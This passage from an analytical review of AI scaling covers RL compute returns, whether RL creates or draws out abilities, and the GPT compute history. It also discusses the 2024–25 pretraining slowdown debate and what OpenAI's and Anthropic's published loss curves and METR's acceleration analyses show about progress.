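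Doubling compute hardly distinguishes the laws. At twice the midpoint's compute, the curve from the 100,000-hour run gives 76% of the total gain, while a straight line touching the curve at its midpoint gives 79%. At ten times the midpoint's compute, the curve gives 98% and the line 148%, which is more than the model can gain. A developer planning a ten-fold increase therefore needs to know where the ceiling is, but a run that has not begun to level off may provide little evidence of its location.

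*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in RL compute. If that held for language models, developers could use small runs to choose the settings for a large one, as they do in pretraining. But the study is about reinforcement learning in general, so its evidence about language models is indirect.

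### Ten-fold increases at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini*, the company increased both RL training compute and reasoning at the time of use by another order of magnitude, and saw the same trend as in pretraining, "more compute = better performance". Khatri and colleagues put the increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 at more than ten-fold and describe a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. But Grok 4 performed only about as well as GPT-5, which used far less compute.

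OpenAI's models allow a closer look, because the company has published their pretraining losses. Kaplan compared these in December 2026 with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the results. Epoch AI's original index gives similar scores, with GPT-4o at 128 in Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (May 2024)* and the two reasoning models in Epoch AI's data on the frontier trend:

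| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | |

o3 scores about 20 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, although the two models have almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

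RL probably accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) concludes. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because training after pretraining includes other methods and o3 also spends far more compute on each answer. The step from o1 to o3 added 4 to 7 points, but OpenAI increased RL compute and reasoning at the time of use together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

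The first step was much larger, at about 15 points, and took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, assuming that o1 was built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult competition mathematics. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, using a tenth more compute for pretraining instead would have removed less than 2% of the reducible loss.

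RL may therefore give each developer a period of faster progress once it is scaled up substantially. The frontier score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 without them. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI accounted for almost all of the acceleration in 2024. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether this was the same effect arriving later. Others attribute the second acceleration to AI systems that help with research, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

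### Ord's argument that RL scales badly

If the early gains were cheap because developers had hardly used RL before, later ones may be very expensive. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, makes this case from OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. In *How well does RL scale*, the essay version, the argument extends to pretraining:

1. Letting a model reason 100 times as long improves its scores about as much as 10,000 times the RL compute. RL thus needs twice as many ten-fold increases.
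2. Earlier estimates suggest that reasoning 1,000 times as long is worth about as much as 100 times the training compute.
3. Together, these imply that 1,000,000 times the RL compute is worth about 100 times the pretraining compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.

On these figures, ten times the RL compute gives the same gain as 2.2 times the pretraining compute. Ord thinks this fits how little information a model gets from RL, where it may receive only one score for thousands of tokens. The model's attempts may also get longer as training goes on, in which case each step takes more compute than the last. If the length grew in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times the compute would allow only 10 times as many steps.

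Such poor returns can go unnoticed while RL uses little compute. If a developer starts with 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the first ten-fold increase in RL compute raises total training compute by only 9% and the second by 82%, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing ten-fold every three to five months, a pace no company could keep up once RL made up a large part of its budget. Ord expects most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning, which the developer has to pay for every time someone uses the model.

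Epoch AI's finding that RL brought more capability per operation than pretraining is compatible with this. Epoch AI compared equal amounts of compute when RL was still a small part of training, while Ord compares equal multiples. Each ten-fold increase in RL compute adds ten times as much compute as the one before, so developers can get good value from the first and still be unable to afford the fourth.

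Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Ord that letting a model reason for longer is often cheaper than more RL when the model can already solve the task that way. But it argues that there is little data on RL and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. The cost of reaching a given level of capability also falls quickly, so the cost burden of long reasoning may not last.

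Khatri's results give another reason to doubt that ten times the compute always gives the same improvement. On an S-shaped curve, the gain depends on the starting point, and it also changes with the training recipe and the size of the model. Ord's million-fold figure is best read as a rough estimate for OpenAI's early reasoning models. His more general point, that ten-fold increases get expensive once RL is a large part of training, does not depend on that figure.

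### Whether RL creates abilities or draws them out

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model new abilities or only makes reliable what the base model could already do occasionally. Pachocki leans towards the second view, writing that the methods used to build AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

The way RL works gives this view some support, since a model can learn from a problem only if some of its attempts succeed. If it has a 10% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include at least one success 81% of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, that falls to 1.6%, and if it is zero, the model never gets a right answer to learn from. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early example, could already solve some of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when RL began, and its score rose from 10% to 71%.

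R1-Zero's RL also used much less compute than its pretraining, which would be surprising if the model had been learning mathematics from scratch. Khatri and colleagues put the RL at 3.75% of pretraining compute, and Epoch AI put it at a fifth. The larger model in Khatri's study had a higher ceiling, which suggests that the base model limits what RL can achieve. The earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues, that base models fall furthest below their attainable scores in mathematics and instruction-following, also suggests that RL draws on abilities the model already has.

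Some evidence suggests that RL can also give a model new abilities. ProRL, a 2025 study that Khatri and colleagues describe, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. It reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, and the small model rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks. Epoch AI also holds that RL lets models do tasks they could not have done before, however long they reasoned when used. A model could gain such abilities in stages, if practice on easier problems taught it steps that gave it a small chance of solving harder ones.

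Average pass rates cannot show which of the two views is right. Suppose a model's average pass rate on 100 problems rises from 25% to 60% during training. It might have gone from solving each problem in 25% of attempts to solving each in 60%, or from always solving 25 of the problems and never the rest to always solving 60. The training curve would be the same in both cases, but only in the second can the model solve problems it couldn't solve before. To tell the two apart, researchers have to sample the base model a very large number of times on the problems it seems unable to solve. Even if every attempt fails, they can conclude only that success is extremely rare, not that it is impossible.

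The view that RL draws out existing abilities better explains the large early gains, which took little compute and started from abilities the models already had in part. It is less convincing for long training runs, where a model may build each new skill on the last. The difference matters more to a developer deciding where to use the next ten-fold increase in compute than to someone who uses the model. If RL mostly draws out existing abilities, its gains will run out unless pretraining keeps supplying better base models.

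## What ten-fold increases have bought in frontier models

OpenAI's GPT series is the longest public record of one company training ever larger language models. From GPT-2 to GPT-4.5, training compute rose by a factor of roughly 50,000:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ | | 1.5 billion parameters |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 75 times | 175 billion parameters, with nearly the same design; learned many tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
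| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 67 times | Size and training text undisclosed; further training on human feedback; MMLU score of 86%, against GPT-3's 44% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | about 2 × 10²⁶ | about 10 times | Size and training text undisclosed; knew more facts and invented fewer |

The first three compute figures come from Ord's essay. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4.5, so the one here is an estimate. It relies on Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who said when the model came out that each increase of 0.5 in the version number stands for roughly ten times the pretraining compute. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

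These models differed in more than compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU with less than twice GPT-3's compute, because DeepMind trained a smaller model on much more text. More than half of the 42-point gain between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was therefore possible without a ten-fold increase in compute. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is better evidence of what compute does, since OpenAI kept the design nearly the same and trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens.

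### The slowdown dispute of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered on social media that "there is no wall".

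The first report compared unequal increases in training compute. There were nearly two ten-fold increases between GPT-3 and GPT-4 but only about one between GPT-4 and Orion, so anyone who believed the scaling laws should have expected a smaller improvement from Orion.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a "giant, expensive model" and warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API within five months. Karpathy found it slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. In his informal poll, readers preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-4.5's in four of five comparisons.

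OpenAI's own test results were more favourable, but they also showed why the model disappointed people:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 31% | 38% | 61% |
| MMLU in several languages | 82% | 85% | 81% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests but lost on three of them to o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

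Sceptics concluded that the gains from pretraining were running out and that AI progress would slow as a result. Others replied that GPT-4.5 was about as good as expected for its compute, and that reasoning models offered a cheaper way to make progress. The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks supports part of each view. GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 above GPT-4 on that scale, and they estimate that ten times the compute adds 0.39, so by this measure the extra compute improved the model about as much as expected.

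But OpenAI also had two more years of research to use. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured for the best models, better methods and data should have added another 0.59, for a total of about 0.98. GPT-4.5 gained only half of that, probably because much of the progress in methods over those two years was in training models to reason, and GPT-4.5 did not get that training. The calculation is rough, because the estimated gain from compute is based on a few Llama models and ranges from 0.28 to 0.46.

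### Capability scores during the supposed slowdown

Progress in AI as a whole did not slow. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, began to grow 40% faster that October. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, ironically, the faster trend began just when people were saying pretraining had hit a wall.

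New models also took the lead more often. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for about a year after March 2023. Of the later leaders, o1 stayed first the longest, at just over three months. This may partly reflect stronger competition between companies.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of capability and checking which best predicted later results. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

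The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so the model has less opportunity to benefit from long reasoning. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change with confidence. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and RL is easiest to apply. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

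All this is evidence against a general slowdown, but it does not settle the dispute about pretraining, because reasoning training could have raised the scores even if base models had stopped improving. Outsiders needed the base models' losses to find out whether those models were still improving.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's researchers had been tracking loss all along. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, the researchers judged GPT-4.5 mainly by its loss on internal code that they kept out of the training data. Public benchmarks had become unreliable because their questions, or close variants, often appear in the training text.

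In November 2026, Pachocki published such losses for 13 models, all measured on the same code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives several of the figures, and those for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the ones that Kaplan later compared with capability scores:

| | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 37% |
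| GPT-4 (2023) | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | 42% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, at the end of 2025, except that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss. According to Mowshowitz, the loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. The loss then fell much further with GPT-6.2, and it is lower still for an unreleased internal model.

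The sceptics were right that OpenAI's base models had stopped improving much, but wrong if they thought the models could not improve further. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as proof of the title's claim. That is a fair reading of 2026, but the chart also shows a long plateau just before then.

Pachocki's link between loss and mathematics is based on one company's models and doesn't establish a threshold. The model at 0.76 also had further training and time to reason. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, and o3 far outperformed GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A low loss may have been necessary for the new mathematics, but we can't tell from these figures whether it was sufficient, or whether a model at 0.80 with better reasoning training would have failed.

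### The faster fall since February 2026

Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The fit was best when the lines met at February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

The fit leaves out the unreleased model, but the steep line still depends on only a few models. Other ways of fitting the trend give a four- to ten-fold speed-up, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work. There is therefore little doubt that the loss began to fall faster, but the reason is disputed.

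**AI-assisted research.** By 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading companies, and they may have found better pretraining methods sooner than people would have. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

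Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help that would take:

1. Capability depends on both compute and methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. With compute contributing 41% of the original growth, as in the middle estimate from Epoch AI's review, they would have to improve 2.7 times as fast.
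2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a 2.7-fold speed-up with no extra compute requires about 2.7², or 7 times, as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close. But the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it shows what that explanation requires without testing it. METR's estimate of the speed-up is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. None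 of this evidence is about OpenAI or loss.

**Delayed gains arriving together.** *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's bend can be explained without a new cause. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding better methods that no successful large run had used. Once the company solved its problems, it applied all of these methods at once, with far more computing hardware than it had when the stall began. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a base model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. METR's bend occurs at almost exactly the same date as Spud.

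If this is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than either line. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.15 in at most three years and eight months, or roughly 0.04 a year. That is about twice the earlier rate and a quarter of the recent one.

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of how the company measured loss. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text, so the results may not be typical of text in general. The test text is also all code, and recent models have been trained with more emphasis on code. Their loss on code could therefore have dropped sharply while their loss on other text fell at its usual pace.

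Ivanov found some evidence against the second concern. He took the base models behind 19 open reasoning models and measured their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses were strongly correlated, and each predicted the models' capability about equally well. But OpenAI may have shifted its training text towards code more than the developers of these open models did.

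Mowshowitz mentions another measurement problem. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, so each token is harder to predict. Suppose GPT-4 splits a passage into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 910. If GPT-4o splits it into 950 tokens with an average loss of 0.904, its total is 859. The total falls by nearly 6%, although the loss per token falls by less than 1%. An uncorrected chart would therefore make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerate the bend.

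The delayed-gains account fits the timing best. It also explains the flat stretch, which the AI-assisted research account does not. But both could be true, because AI systems may have helped solve OpenAI's pretraining problems or find some of the improvements that arrived together.

### Why the capability indices show no matching bend

METR found no faster growth in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index at the time corresponding to a seven-fold change in the rate at which loss falls, although such a change might be expected to make capability scores grow faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the METR Capability Index alongside other measures.

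Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December 2026. Techkoll reports that they think models differ in two ways: how well the base model predicts text, and how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens, for example to reason, check its work or try again. Progress in the second can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays almost the same, because loss reflects only the first. The two indices reflect both kinds of progress because they allow models to use output tokens flexibly.

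OpenAI's models have relied to different degrees over time on better base models and better use of output tokens. Suppose that in 2025 better use of output tokens added 12 points to an index and better base models added 3, and that in 2026 each added 7 or 8. The index would rise by about 15 points in both years, although better base models would contribute more than twice as much in the second.

METR publishes such notes with less review than its reports, and the researchers call this only a possible explanation. Other evidence makes it plausible. Among the open models that Ivanov studied, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed base-model loss, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. At least for these models, then, a large part of progress is not reflected in the loss.

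WeirdML scores did not accelerate up to early 2026, which also fits, since that test limits how much a model can gain from extra attempts and tools. If METR's researchers are right, scores on tests that tightly limit output should have started to rise faster in 2026, as base models improved. Those scores would be a better check than the two indices, where the two effects can offset each other.

Each index has its own scale, and a fixed drop in loss need not add a fixed number of points. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the capabilities they test are getting harder to measure, which would make a recent acceleration easier to miss.

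### Anthropic's loss record

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. They suggest that the difference is partly due to the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. One would expect this if OpenAI's sharp bend were partly a recovery from its stalled pretraining.

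The two curves don't show which company has the better base model, because each company measured loss on its own text. Tokenizers also differ. Ivanov corrected for this by making the loss independent of the tokenizer, which researchers can do by dividing a passage's total loss by its length in characters or bytes instead of tokens. But that doesn't help if the passages are different. For a fair comparison, both companies would have to test their models on the same text, and that text could not be in either model's training data.

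Kaplan also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If the estimate for GPT-4 is right, these models used less than five times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They probably used less than GPT-4.5, and they are far more capable than either.

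The Claude figures support Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent gains. Training compute grew less than ten-fold over GPT-4, which could not plausibly explain such a large improvement alone. But the figures cover only the compute used to train the models, not the compute used for the experiments behind them, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

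### What losses plotted against time can show about compute

Both companies plot loss against time, so their curves combine the effects of compute, methods and training text. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to draw it.

Without them, outsiders can only calculate how much compute a fall in loss would have required if methods had stayed the same, and the answer depends on the irreducible loss of OpenAI's test code, which nobody outside the company knows. The table uses the exponent from the refitted Chinchilla formula, by which ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. It starts from GPT-4's loss of 0.91:

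| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed to reach 0.76 | Loss expected from ten times GPT-4's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7 times GPT-4's | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 13 times | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 41 times | 0.81 |
| 0.65 | about 130 times | 0.82 |

The same fall in loss could thus be equivalent to less than one ten-fold increase in compute or to more than two.

GPT-4.5 is a rough test of the last column. Its actual loss was 0.876, higher than any of the predictions. The formula would match that result only if the irreducible loss were about 0.81, but OpenAI's later models have reached losses well below that. Either GPT-4.5 used much less than ten times GPT-4's compute, the Chinchilla exponent is too high for this kind of text, the change of tokenizer hides part of the gain, or the run fell short of what a well-tuned model of its size could achieve. The last possibility would fit gw's account of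 OpenAI's pretraining problems.

OpenAI's record shows that the irreducible loss on its test code is below 0.76, so base models in 2024 and 2025 had not reached the limit of what pretraining could achieve. But developers cannot predict from either company's chart how far the loss will fall with the next ten-fold increase in compute.
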